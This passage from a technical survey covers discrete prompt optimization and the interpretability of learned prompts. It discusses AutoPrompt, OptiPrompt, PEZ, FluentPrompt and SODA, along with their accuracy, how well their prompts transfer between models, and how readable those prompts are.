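AutoPrompt's effect on accuracy varied widely between relations. For place of birth, the handwritten prompt "was born in" did slightly better than AutoPrompt (21.1% against 19.9%). For "capital of", accuracy fell from 73.9% with the handwritten prompt to 40.2% with AutoPrompt. For the position an athlete plays, it rose from 0.5% to 41.7%, with the trigger tokens "played colors skier ↔ defensive". Shin and colleagues point out that such prompts are ungrammatical but contain words related to the topic.

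### Recalling facts or learning to guess them

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found a different explanation for the sports result. The prompt makes BERT predict "midfielder" more than 95% of the time. Midfielders make up 41.7% of the correct answers, so a model that always predicted "midfielder" would match AutoPrompt's score without using any information about the athletes.

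The training facts can help predict LAMA's test facts because the answers follow patterns. LAMA's users had assumed otherwise, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. But in the "continent" relation, 72% of the answers are Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the words in each subject's name, and it got 24.6% of LAMA right without using a language model. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

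Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of shortcut by barring proper nouns and correct answers from the trigger tokens, but another prompt, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", still makes BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position someone held. Ordinary language can have a similar effect. When LPAQA changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT's share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

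Zhong and colleagues also introduced OptiPrompt, which trains a soft prompt for each relation on the same facts. With five vectors it scored 47.6%, against 42.2% for AutoPrompt's published five-token prompts on the same test. Starting the vectors from the handwritten prompts raised the score to 48.6%. OptiPrompt did better on most relations, but the handwritten prompts scored highest on the two relations about capitals, at 68.0%. The researchers suspect that few prompts work well for those relations and that optimization has trouble finding them.

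To see how much of this was recall, they divided the facts into an easy group, which at least one of three models could predict from the training data, and a hard group of the rest. One of the three was the simple statistical model. The other two were BERT models that they fine-tuned after randomizing the weights or token embeddings. In a separate control, they trained prompts for a BERT with entirely random weights. This network contains no facts, so any correct answer must come from what the prompt learned in training.

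| Test | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |
| Random BERT | – | – | 0.0% | 19.9% |

(The last row comes from a slightly smaller test set, on which OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the real BERT.)

Most of AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts came from the easy facts, where it gained 26.7 points, compared with 2.4 on the hard facts. OptiPrompt beat AutoPrompt by similar margins on both. If the retained-gain formula uses the handwritten prompt as its baseline instead of no prompt, AutoPrompt achieved 78% of the soft prompt's gain on the easy facts but only 28% on the hard ones. The overall figure of 63% therefore overstates how well text prompts recalled facts.

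The random network shows that a soft prompt can learn answers from the training data. OptiPrompt mostly did this by making the network give the most common answer to every question. For "languages spoken", it did somewhat better by making the network answer "English" for some subjects and "French" for others.

AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random network doesn't show that its prompts only recall facts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a random network is harder to search. With the real BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that almost always gave the most common answer. When they replaced only BERT's embeddings with random ones, AutoPrompt scored above zero, reaching 57.5% on continents by exploiting the most common answer.

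Subtracting the random network's 19.9% from OptiPrompt's score does not isolate BERT's knowledge either. BERT may have stored some of the facts that a prompt could also learn to predict from the training data. Handwritten prompts, which were not fitted to the training data, got 41.5% of the easy facts right. Some hard facts may also follow patterns that the three models missed.

Later work on factual knowledge relies less on finding one optimal prompt. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) uses many wordings for each fact and finds that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as stored if some suitable context leads the model to reproduce it, but as known only if the model can answer across different phrasings and in both directions. Success with a single trained prompt would not meet the second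 standard.

### Other models

The gap between text and soft prompts depends heavily on the model. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* ran AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt on 15 models. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, made a similar comparison with OPT, a family of models that generate text from left to right. The table's last column gives AutoPrompt's gain over the handwritten prompt as a share of OptiPrompt's gain, calculated from the published scores. The test sets differ from those above, so scores can be compared only within a row.

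| Model | Handwritten | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8% | 50.1% | 48.3% | 114% |
| T5-Large | 28.2% | 42.0% | 44.4% | 85% |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0% | 15.4% | 47.8% | −5% |
| Average of 15 models | 22.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 50% |
| OPT-1.3b | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% | 59% |

On BERT-base, AutoPrompt's text prompts did slightly better than soft prompts. On GPT-2 XL, they did worse than the handwritten prompt, while a soft prompt was nearly three times as accurate as the handwritten one. Kervadec and colleagues kept only the relations for which every method had at least one prompt above 10% accuracy, so the OPT result doesn't show that AutoPrompt generally works well on left-to-right models.

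At least part of the loss on GPT-2 XL comes from the search rather than from the limits of text. The same study tested a variant in which BERT-base generated candidate tokens and GPT-2 Medium selected among them. The resulting prompts scored 23.2% on GPT-2 XL, even though it was not used in the search. The search with GPT-2 XL's own gradients had therefore missed much better prompts, so a searched prompt's score is only a lower bound on what text can achieve.

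The prompts also transferred poorly between models, even though they were text. Prompts found with BERT-base averaged 26.9% across the 15 models, about the same as always giving the most common answer for each relation. T5-Large scored 32.3% with the BERT-base prompts and 42.0% with its own. Using BERT-base to propose tokens and T5-Large to choose among them raised the average to 29.5%, but most other pairings helped little or not at all. Using T5-Large to propose tokens and GPT-2 Medium to choose among them lowered the average to 16.0%.

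### Reading the searched prompts

Kervadec and colleagues found that models process searched prompts differently from human ones, even when both work. On OPT-1.3b, the searched prompts had an average perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts. They also activated largely different network units. On a 100-point scale, the overlap was 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds and 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind. So a searched prompt may not work the way a similar English instruction does, even if its words suit the task.

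Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 ten-token prompts, each of which makes the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model produce a particular continuation. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. They found the prompts with a coordinate search, developed after AutoPrompt, that considers swaps at every position. Other researchers use this search to reconstruct prompts.

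They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Others were keywords with few substitutes, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the output. The researchers could often tell which tokens mattered, but they could see the output, and an auditor with only the prompt would find this harder.

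Word order matters too, even though the prompts look like jumbled lists. In the 15-model study, shuffling the tokens of BERT-base's prompts reduced their accuracy to 23% of its original level. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) also found AutoPrompt sensitive to shuffling on inference tasks, though fairly robust to deleting tokens. AutoPrompt's prompts generalized poorly from one inference dataset to another.

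By 2024, Rakotonirina and colleagues considered the original aim of replacing handwritten prompts "somewhat obsolete" because newer models follow ordinary instructions well. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a shift toward methods in which language models write and rank candidate prompts. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2026) still uses gradients to identify which parts of a readable prompt to change, but a language model then suggests natural-language replacements.

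## Projecting during training: the PEZ algorithm

Rounding a finished soft prompt works badly partly because nothing in training favours vectors whose nearest tokens perform well. AutoPrompt avoids this by working with text throughout, but it has to run the model on every candidate token. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches in the PEZ algorithm. PEZ keeps a continuous prompt, as prompt tuning does, but rounds it to real tokens every time the model runs. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

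### Two ways to project

The simplest way to use gradient descent on text is to take a step and round the result at once:

P ← Proj(P − γ · ∇L(P))

Here P holds the prompt's vectors, L is the loss, γ is the learning rate, and Proj replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. Wen and colleagues use this rule as a simplified version of AutoPrompt. It moves to whichever token is nearest after the step, without testing candidates as the full AutoPrompt does.

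Simplified AutoPrompt can lose progress when it rounds. If a step is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token, rounding returns the vector to where it started. The next step begins from the same place and usually ends there too.

PEZ changes what gets rounded:

1. Start a continuous copy of the prompt at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Round the copy to its nearest tokens and run the model on those tokens with a batch of examples.
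3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the rounded tokens.
4. Apply that gradient to the copy, and leave the copy unrounded.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then round the copy one last time and return the text.

As a formula, the update is

P ← P − γ · ∇L(Proj(P))

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings at 0 and 1, and the loss at position x is (x − 0.7)². The token at 1 has the lower loss, 0.09 against 0.49 for the token at 0. The gradient is −1.4 at 0 and 0.6 at 1. Both methods start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.25.

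| Step | Simplified AutoPrompt, before rounding | After rounding | PEZ copy | Its nearest token | Gradient there | Copy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.75 |

Simplified AutoPrompt repeatedly moves to 0.35 and returns to 0, so it never reaches the better token. PEZ accumulates its steps, so two steps of 0.35 bring it to 0.7, which is past the midpoint, and it switches to the better token.

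At step 5 the model is using the worse token again, because the best position, 0.7, lies between the two tokens and the gradient at 1 pushes the copy back. In the long run PEZ uses the better token in 70% of steps. The last text is therefore not always the best, so it makes sense to check the text during training. In their main language experiments, Wen and colleagues scored the prompt on 5,000 held-out examples every 100 steps.

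The example also shows why simplified AutoPrompt depends so much on its learning rate. It reaches the better token and stays there only if the learning rate is between about 0.36 and 0.83. Below that range it never leaves 0, and above it, it jumps back and forth. PEZ would reach the better token even with a learning rate of 0.001, after 358 steps. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they recovered prompts from images. PEZ worked well with learning rates from 0.001 to 100, while simplified AutoPrompt was little better than a random prompt at low learning rates.

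PEZ updates the copy using the gradient computed at its nearest token. This is not true gradient descent on the copy. A tiny movement of the copy normally leaves its nearest token unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either, and the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. PEZ's update works if the loss near the current token is a good predictor of the loss at a different token. AutoPrompt makes the same assumption when it ranks candidates.

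The continuous copy looks like a soft prompt, but PEZ uses it to accumulate gradients. The model never runs on the copy during training, and nothing requires the copy to perform well as a prompt. The text PEZ produces is therefore not a translation of a soft prompt that someone could have used instead, and an auditor can't use it to learn what such a soft prompt does.

### An idea from quantized networks

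Wen and colleagues took the idea of a continuous copy from work on networks with quantized weights, where each weight can take only a few values, such as −1 and +1. A gradient step is usually much smaller than the gap between allowed values, so rounding after every step tends to undo the update, as it does with tokens.

According to Wen and colleagues, researchers first trained quantized networks by rounding their weights between steps, which lacks the convergence guarantees of continuous optimization. Newer optimizers, such as BinaryConnect (2015), keep a continuous copy of the weights, give higher accuracy and avoid local minima. Tom Goldstein, who co-wrote the PEZ paper, had also co-written a 2017 study of how quantized networks train.

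The analogy is imperfect. A weight with two allowed values lies on a line, so a copy that moves far enough in the right direction must reach the other value. A token embedding has thousands of dimensions and tens of thousands of possible replacements. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that ordinary soft prompts can move a long way without getting closer to any new token. A PEZ copy might do the same, and the text would then stay unchanged no matter how many gradients the copy accumulated.

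### Classification with GPT-2 Large

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on SST-2 film reviews, Amazon product reviews and AGNews articles. They put ten learned tokens before each text and a short template after it. For reviews the template was "It was ___", and GPT-2 Large chose between "positive" and "negative". For news it was "It was about ___", with four topics to choose from. The "no prompt" scores below are for the template alone.

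A second experiment on AGNews used only two or four training examples per class, with three learned tokens placed after the article instead of ten before it. The retained gains are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Task | No prompt | PEZ text | Soft prompt | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, full data | 80.84% | 88.12% | 93.35% | 58% |
| AGNews, full data | 58.34% | 77.06% | 92.76% | 54% |
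| AGNews, two examples per class | 58.34% | 70.93% | 74.92% | 76% |
| AGNews, four examples per class | 58.34% | 74.15% | 79.93% | 73% |

(The few-example rows use a version of PEZ with a fluency penalty, which makes improbable text costly. Without it, the retained gains were 71% and 72%.)

These are far better results than one-shot rounding usually gives. PEZ kept more than half of the soft prompt's gain in every row.

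The percentages in the last two rows are higher because the soft prompt was much weaker there, with only eight or sixteen examples to learn from. PEZ's accuracy was also lower than with the full data. Going from eight examples to the full dataset raised the soft prompt's accuracy by 18 points and PEZ's by only 6. The soft prompt seems to have been able to make more use of the extra data than ten tokens of text could, though the two experiments also differ in the length and position of the prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

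PEZ's advantage over other text methods was small. On SST-2, simplified AutoPrompt scored 87.56% and FluentPrompt, which adds random noise to each step and penalizes improbable text, scored 88.33%. On Amazon reviews, all the text methods scored between 87.4% and 87.8%, while the soft prompt scored 94.65%. PEZ did clearly better only on AGNews, by about 2.5 points. So once researchers have tuned the learning rate, it often matters little whether a method rounds after each step or keeps a continuous copy, and most of the gap to the soft prompt remains either way.

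The comparison with AutoPrompt is also limited. Wen and colleagues found that a simplified AutoPrompt did better on SST-2 than the full method with a single candidate, and they used the simplified version as their baseline to avoid extra model runs. Their results don't show how PEZ compares with an AutoPrompt search that tests 10 to 100 candidates.

The learned prompts are not readable English. One prompt for film reviews, trained with the fluency penalty, was "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay". Several of its words suit the task. Wen and colleagues started the prompts at the class labels, but they report that every token moved away during training, so the search must have found "negative" again. Some of the three-token news prompts contained "BBC", and others described the article as a blog post, as in "Blog Revolution analyze". A person could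 take a usable idea from these, though Wen and colleagues found many other prompts to be gibberish.

### Moving the text to other models

To test how well the text transfers, Wen and colleagues ran each method's five best SST-2 prompts on four larger models. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Large (source) | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL (3B) | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
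| None | 80.84 | 73.85 | 52.75 | 72.48 | 58.72 |
| Simplified AutoPrompt | 87.56 | 78.19 | 56.01 | 73.69 | 65.28 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33 | 78.53 | 55.64 | 70.39 | 61.74 |
| PEZ, no fluency penalty | 88.12 | 77.80 | 61.12 | 76.93 | 71.72 |
| PEZ, fluency penalty | 88.05 | 79.72 | 63.30 | 77.18 | 72.39 |

PEZ stands out when prompts are transferred to another model. The methods perform almost equally on the source model, but on OPT-6.7B the PEZ prompts raise accuracy by 13 to 14 points, compared with 7 for simplified AutoPrompt and 3 for FluentPrompt. No part of the algorithm is designed to improve transfer, and Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

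The improvement on OPT-6.7B is large partly because the model does so badly without a prompt. Even with PEZ's text, it scores lower than GPT-2 Large does with no prompt. The table also has no score for a prompt trained on OPT-6.7B itself, so it can't show how much of the possible gain the transferred text achieved.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the fluency penalty helps prompts transfer, but the evidence on SST-2 is weak. The version with the penalty did better on all four models, but by only 0.3 to 2.2 points, and accuracy varied widely between prompts. For PEZ on OPT-6.7B, they report standard deviations of 7 points without the penalty and 4 with it. They also say that all the methods transferred successfully, but OPT-2.7B did slightly worse with FluentPrompt's text than with no prompt.

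When the researchers moved news prompts from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL, PEZ with the fluency penalty again did best, at 67.6%, but PEZ without it scored 59.5%, below simplified AutoPrompt (63.8%) and FluentPrompt (61.6%). The template alone scored 52.4%. So the fluency penalty may help on this task, and the continuous copy doesn't by itself guarantee better transfer.

### Prompts recovered from images

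Most of the paper is about images. Given a picture, PEZ looks for a text that makes an image generator produce something similar.

It does this through CLIP, a pair of networks trained together so that an image and a matching caption give similar vectors. If g(x) is CLIP's vector for the target image x and f(P) is its vector for the prompt, PEZ minimizes

L(P, x) = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

where cos is cosine similarity. The generator in these experiments, Stable Diffusion 2, uses the same text encoder f. Wen and colleagues could therefore optimize a prompt with CLIP alone and never had to compute gradients through the generator, which is much more expensive.

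"Hard Prompts Made Easy" tests PEZ on 100 images from each of four sources: LAION (pictures from the internet), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). PEZ ran for 3,000 steps on each image, an image generator produced new images from the recovered text, and a larger CLIP model measured how similar these were to the original. The larger model gives a fairer score than the model PEZ optimized against, because it wasn't used to find the prompts.

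The main comparison is with CLIP Interrogator, which writes a caption with a separate captioning network and then adds keywords from a bank of more than 100,000 phrases and artists' names. Its prompts fill CLIP's 77-token limit, while PEZ used eight tokens.

| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| PEZ, best of five starts | 8 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.614 | 0.722 |
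| Simplified AutoPrompt | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ came close to CLIP Interrogator on two of the sources and beat it on portraits. CLIP Interrogator did much better on Lexica.art, but its keyword bank contains most of the phrases in that dataset. The bank has few words for real faces, which may explain why PEZ did better on portraits. Restricting PEZ to tokens from the same bank raised its Lexica.art score to 0.740.

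The eight-token row is a harsh comparison for CLIP Interrogator, which builds long prompts, because eight tokens hold little more than the start of a caption. The comparison does show how much PEZ fits into a short text, but simplified AutoPrompt again scored only about 0.01 lower than PEZ.

The soft prompt's low score is the oddest result in the table, since a soft prompt has more freedom than any text of the same length. Wen and colleagues trained the vectors to match the image in CLIP and then gave them to Stable Diffusion, so the score measures how well the vectors transfer to a use they weren't trained for. It doesn't show that eight vectors hold less information about an image than eight tokens.

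One likely reason for the poor transfer is that CLIP's loss depends on a single vector for the whole prompt, while Stable Diffusion also uses the encoder's output at each token position. Free vectors can give the right overall vector and still produce unusual outputs at individual positions. Real tokens limit how unusual those outputs can be. Wen and colleagues don't test this explanation. Either way, the row can't serve as the soft-prompt score in a retained-gain calculation. That score would require training the soft prompt through the generator itself, which Wen and colleagues describe as effective but very computationally demanding.

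Longer text prompts show a milder form of the same problem. In tests of lengths from 4 to 64 tokens, longer prompts always matched the target better in CLIP, but the generated images were most similar to the original at 16 tokens and less similar beyond that. The extra tokens fitted details of CLIP's score that didn't carry over to the generator.

The recovered text often names what is in the picture. For an image of a campfire under the Milky Way, PEZ found "prevmaverick ask figurative ecuador ntvmilkyway campfire". It's harder to tell which of the other tokens matter, because some that look meaningless still affect the image. Wen and colleagues tried removing words from the prompt "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest", which produces a surfer inside a wave. They found that "assaulted" and "nbappinterest" were unnecessary. But when they removed "regrann", which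 isn't a word and has no obvious link to surfing, the images could include a second person or a broken surfboard.

People can still edit and combine these prompts. Joining the text recovered from a painting of horses on a beach to the text from a forest sunset produced an image with elements of both. PEZ can also shorten a handwritten prompt by using CLIP's vector for the long prompt as the target instead of an image. The researchers report that similarity stayed high even when the new prompt had less than 30% of the original's tokens. This suggests that long image prompts contain a lot of repetition, at least for CLIP's text encoder.

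### The BoolQ failure

Patel and colleagues had much less success with PEZ. On BoolQ with T5-small, the text it produced did no better than using no prompt. They concluded that PEZ had probably failed to converge and dropped their plan to add a readability penalty to it.

The dataset's class balance supports the suspicion that T5-small gave one constant answer with the soft prompt and the other without it. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62.31% of the training answers are "yes", and that always giving the more common answer scores 62%. Always answering "yes" would therefore match the soft prompt's 62%, and always answering "no" would match the 38% scored both with PEZ and with no prompt.

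Patel and colleagues' scoring method makes such a switch easy. They compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the output and took the higher one. A prompt could move accuracy from 38% to 62% just by making "yes" a little more probable, without helping the model read the passage. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how often the model gave each answer.

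BoolQ is also a hard test for such a small model. Its questions come from real Google searches, and Clark and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of those they analysed could be answered by spotting a paraphrase in the passage. Their best model without training on related tasks or large-scale pretraining reached 69.6%, about 8 points above always giving the more common answer.

If this reading is right, the experiment is poor evidence about how much of a soft prompt's skill can be kept in text, because the soft prompt may have had no skill to preserve. PEZ still failed, because it seems that some text ought to make a model prefer "yes" to "no", and a search that can't find it is not working well. This fits Patel and colleagues' explanation, that the optimization failed, better than the idea that no suitable text exists.

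Their readability scores also show that real tokens don't make a prompt readable. At 5 tokens, PEZ's text scored 8.1 on their perplexity measure, where lower is better, compared with 6.2 for the nearest tokens of an ordinary soft prompt and 2.6 for natural text. At 20 tokens PEZ was again worse than the rounded soft prompt, and at 100 tokens it was somewhat better. (The values are so low that they are probably logarithms of perplexity.)

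### Newer models and methods

PEZ performs worse than newer token searches. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 methods on four recent open models with the same compute limit, and PEZ ranked behind most of them.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested PEZ and other methods on a problem with a known answer. They gave a small model, TinyStories-33M, inputs of one to ten random tokens, recorded its scores for the next token, and used each method to search for the input that produced those scores. A correct text is certain to exist, so each search result can be checked against it.

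PEZ recovered 14.1% of the inputs exactly. GCG, a descendant of AutoPrompt that tests swaps at all positions, recovered 11.8%. A method that trained free vectors and then rounded them to the nearest tokens recovered 24.6%, which is surprising because rounding after training works badly for ordinary soft prompts.

The difference is probably due to the task. Here some text reproduces the target scores perfectly, so free vectors that reach a loss of zero may well have converged to that text's embeddings. A soft prompt trained on a dataset has no such text to converge to, and its vectors can end up anywhere. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because the free-vector search used Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each number, while this version of PEZ used plain gradient descent.

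Skapars and colleagues' own method, SODA, recovered 79.5%. Like PEZ, it optimizes continuous values and checks real tokens as it goes, but it optimizes one number per vocabulary token at each position instead of the embeddings themselves. It converts these numbers into weights that add up to 1 and gives the model the weighted average of all the token embeddings at each position. At each step, SODA takes the token with the highest weight at every position, runs the model on that text, and stops if the output matches the target.

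With a standard Adam optimizer, SODA's representation recovered 23.4%, about the same as free vectors, so the weights alone bring no benefit. The improvement came from three changes to the optimizer. It shrinks the numbers toward zero at every step, regularly clears its memory of past gradients, and leaves out one of Adam's usual corrections. Without the shrinking, the result fell to 20.0%. Without the clearing it was 44.2%, and with the usual correction restored it was 45.5%. So at least for short inputs, much of the apparent difficulty of searching for text came from weaknesses in the earlier search methods.

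SODA also has trouble with longer inputs and some larger models. It recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs to TinyStories-33M and 92.2% of those to GPT-2 XL, but 42.4% of those to Qwen-2.5-3B, which has a vocabulary three times as large. For ten-token inputs, it recovered 13.6%, 0.3% and none, respectively. In these tests, Skapars and colleagues gave the methods the model's exact scores. When they gave the methods only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% of the inputs and PEZ 0.9%.

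## Adding a penalty for unreadable text: FluentPrompt and regularized RLPrompt

AutoPrompt and PEZ produce real tokens, but rarely readable text. One remedy is to penalize improbable text during the search, so that the optimizer picks a readable prompt whenever one performs about as well. Accuracy rises slightly in some experiments with such penalties and falls by ten points or more in others.

### Noise and a fluency term

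Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, wanted to know what effective prompts have in common. To find out, they needed many prompts that work and that a person can read. Their method, FluentPrompt, starts from simplified AutoPrompt, which takes a gradient step and immediately rounds the result to the nearest tokens. It adds random noise to each step and a term for fluency to the loss:

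P ← Proj(P − γ · ∇E(P) + √(2γβ) · z)

Here E is the loss, called the energy in the paper, γ is the learning rate, and z is noise freshly drawn from a standard normal distribution. β controls the amount of noise and shrinks from 1 to 0.0001 during training.

The rule comes from Langevin dynamics, a model of a particle that slides downhill while random collisions push it. Without rounding, and with small enough steps, the particle visits each position with a probability proportional to exp(−E/β), so it spends most of its time where energy is low. With rounding, this is no longer guaranteed, but the noise still helps.

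In the two-token example from the previous section, simplified AutoPrompt with a learning rate of 0.25 kept moving from 0 to 0.35 and rounding back to 0. With noise at β = 1, a step from the worse token crosses the midpoint to the better one about 42% of the time, and a step from the better token crosses back about 31% of the time. Once β has fallen to 0.02, these rates fall to 7% and 0.02%, so the search tends to settle on the better token.

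The fluency term is part of the energy:

E(P) = −(1 − λ) · log p(correct label | P, input) − λ · log p(P)

The second probability, p(P), is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each prompt token after the first, given the tokens before it. GPT-2 Large both performs the task and computes p(P). Shi and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.003 and 0.3, and the smallest usually worked best. Even a small λ matters because log p(P) is a sum over the tokens. For a ten-token prompt with a perplexity of 10,000, the fluency term at λ = 0.003 is about 0.25, compared with a task loss of 0.69 for an even guess between two labels.

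### Accuracy and readability

In the 2023 version of the paper, Shi and colleagues generated 40 ten-token prompts per task with each method. The perplexities below are converted from the average log perplexities they report, assuming natural logarithms.

| Task | Empty prompt | Simplified AutoPrompt, average (best) | FluentPrompt, average (best) | Perplexity, simplified AutoPrompt | Perplexity, FluentPrompt |
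|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.5% | 85.0% (90.5%) | 87.5% (90.1%) | 1,080,000 | 10,600 |
| Amazon | 75.8% | 83.4% (87.0%) | 85.2% (88.2%) | 615,000 | 26,900 |
| AGNews | 49.7% | 69.7% (80.5%) | 73.3% (79.5%) | 6,450,000 | 55,800 |

FluentPrompt's average accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher, and its text was far more probable. But its perplexity was still 10,000 or more, much higher than that of ordinary English. The human prompts that Kervadec and colleagues tested had an average perplexity of 400, though with a different model.

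The paper's examples look better because they are selected five-token prompts:

| Task | Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Kubrick, "The Shining | 87.5% | 13.1 |
| SST-2 | disappointing. (then line breaks and a quotation mark) | 84.4% | 4.1 |
| Amazon | mascara (then line breaks) | 82.2% | 47.1 |
| AGNews | netflix/genre/netflix | 71.1% | 281.0 |
| AGNews | pmwiki.php/main/Superhero | 65.0% | 2.4 |

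The first of these nearly matches a gibberish prompt from simplified AutoPrompt, which scored 87.6% with a perplexity above a million. So on SST-2, at least one fluent phrase lowers the score very little. However, a reader could not guess from a film director's name and the title of his film that the prompt is meant to classify reviews. Shi and colleagues found no prompt that described its task or gave an instruction. They suggest that this may be because GPT-2 Large was not trained to follow instructions.

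The 2023 comparison changes the noise and the penalty together, so it doesn't show which one raised accuracy. In the 2022 version, which tested them separately, noise made the prompts more varied but had little consistent effect on average accuracy, while the penalty raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points on SST-2 and AGNews and by 11 points on Amazon. The Amazon result looks unreliable because the later version shows a difference of only 2 points on that task.

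Wen and colleagues tested the same penalty independently. Adding it to PEZ changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on all three tasks and left the prompts unreadable. Their simplified AutoPrompt also had the penalty, so it differed from FluentPrompt only in the noise, and the two scored within a point of each other. FluentPrompt's retained gain was 60% on SST-2 and 47% on AGNews, close to the other text methods. A mild penalty therefore seems to have little effect on either accuracy or readability.

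### What effective prompts have in common

Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts tend to correct the model's bias toward certain labels. GPT-2 may favour "positive" over "negative" before it is given a review, because of how often the words appear in its training data. Suppose the model starts with log-odds of 1.5 in favour of "positive", and each review shifts them by 1 in the right direction. The log-odds are then 2.5 for good reviews and 0.5 for bad ones, so the model labels every review positive. A prompt containing "disappointing" might lower the log-odds by 1.5, which would make every answer correct without improving the model's ability to tell good reviews from bad ones.

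To measure the bias, Shi and colleagues gave the model a neutral sentence, such as "This is a movie review", and computed the entropy of its label probabilities:

H = −Σ p(label) · log p(label)

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally probable. Across FluentPrompt's prompts, higher entropy went with higher accuracy on all three tasks. (The published paper gives two sets of rank correlations: 0.61, 0.75 and 0.43 in the text, and 0.42, 0.76 and 0.57 in a figure caption.)

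They also compared FluentPrompt with a 2021 method by Holtzman and colleagues that makes this correction without a learned prompt. It divides each label's probability by its probability after the neutral sentence. On SST-2, which consists of film reviews, this raised accuracy from 66.5% to 85.6%, or 91% of FluentPrompt's average gain. Most of what the learned text contributed there was therefore a shift in the balance between two words. The correction accounted for 61% of the gain on AGNews but only 4% on Amazon.

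Effective prompts were also related to the topic of the task. Shi and colleagues took the ten best prompts for each task and ten random sentences from the Pile, had GPT-3 continue each one, and counted words from a short list that included "movie", "film" and "director". For SST-2, the effective prompts and their continuations contained 23.4 such words on average, compared with 1.3 for the random sentences. The differences were smaller for Amazon (5.8 against 2.2) and AGNews (3.7 against 0.8).

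This comparison shows that optimized prompts are on topic, but not that being on topic makes them work. Comparing them with optimized prompts that perform badly would be more informative. The random sentences do show that merely inserting text doesn't help, since their accuracy was within 2 points of the empty prompt's on every task.

There is better evidence that balance and topic matter. Shi and colleagues ran a version of FluentPrompt without the correct labels, rewarding only balanced predictions over the whole dataset and text that made the task's inputs more probable. It scored 88.2% on SST-2 and 85.3% on Amazon, about the same as the averages for prompts trained with labels. On AGNews it scored 68.0%, about 5 points below that average. An auditor who read one of the sentiment prompts could therefore learn what the reviews are about and which label the model tends to predict, but may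 find little else in it.

### Measuring faithfulness and scrutability

Patel and colleagues treated readability as a problem of interpretation. They want a prompt to be both faithful and scrutable, their word for text a person can understand. Their three measures of faithfulness from the first section compare the soft prompt with its text by distance, outputs and performance, and a larger difference means a less faithful text.

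The output measure is the average squared difference between the logits (the model's raw scores for each vocabulary token) produced with the soft prompt and those produced with the text. It has a technical flaw because adding the same number to every logit increases this difference without changing any of the probabilities. Comparing the probabilities instead would avoid this.

All three measures of unfaithfulness are zero for any prompt that already consists of tokens, because the model runs on exactly the text that the reader sees. Patel and colleagues therefore turned to methods that produce tokens and concentrated on scrutability, which they measure by perplexity under GPT-2 XL. But zero unfaithfulness in this sense doesn't help a reader much. The Kubrick prompt, for example, doesn't describe the task, although it scores zero on all three measures.

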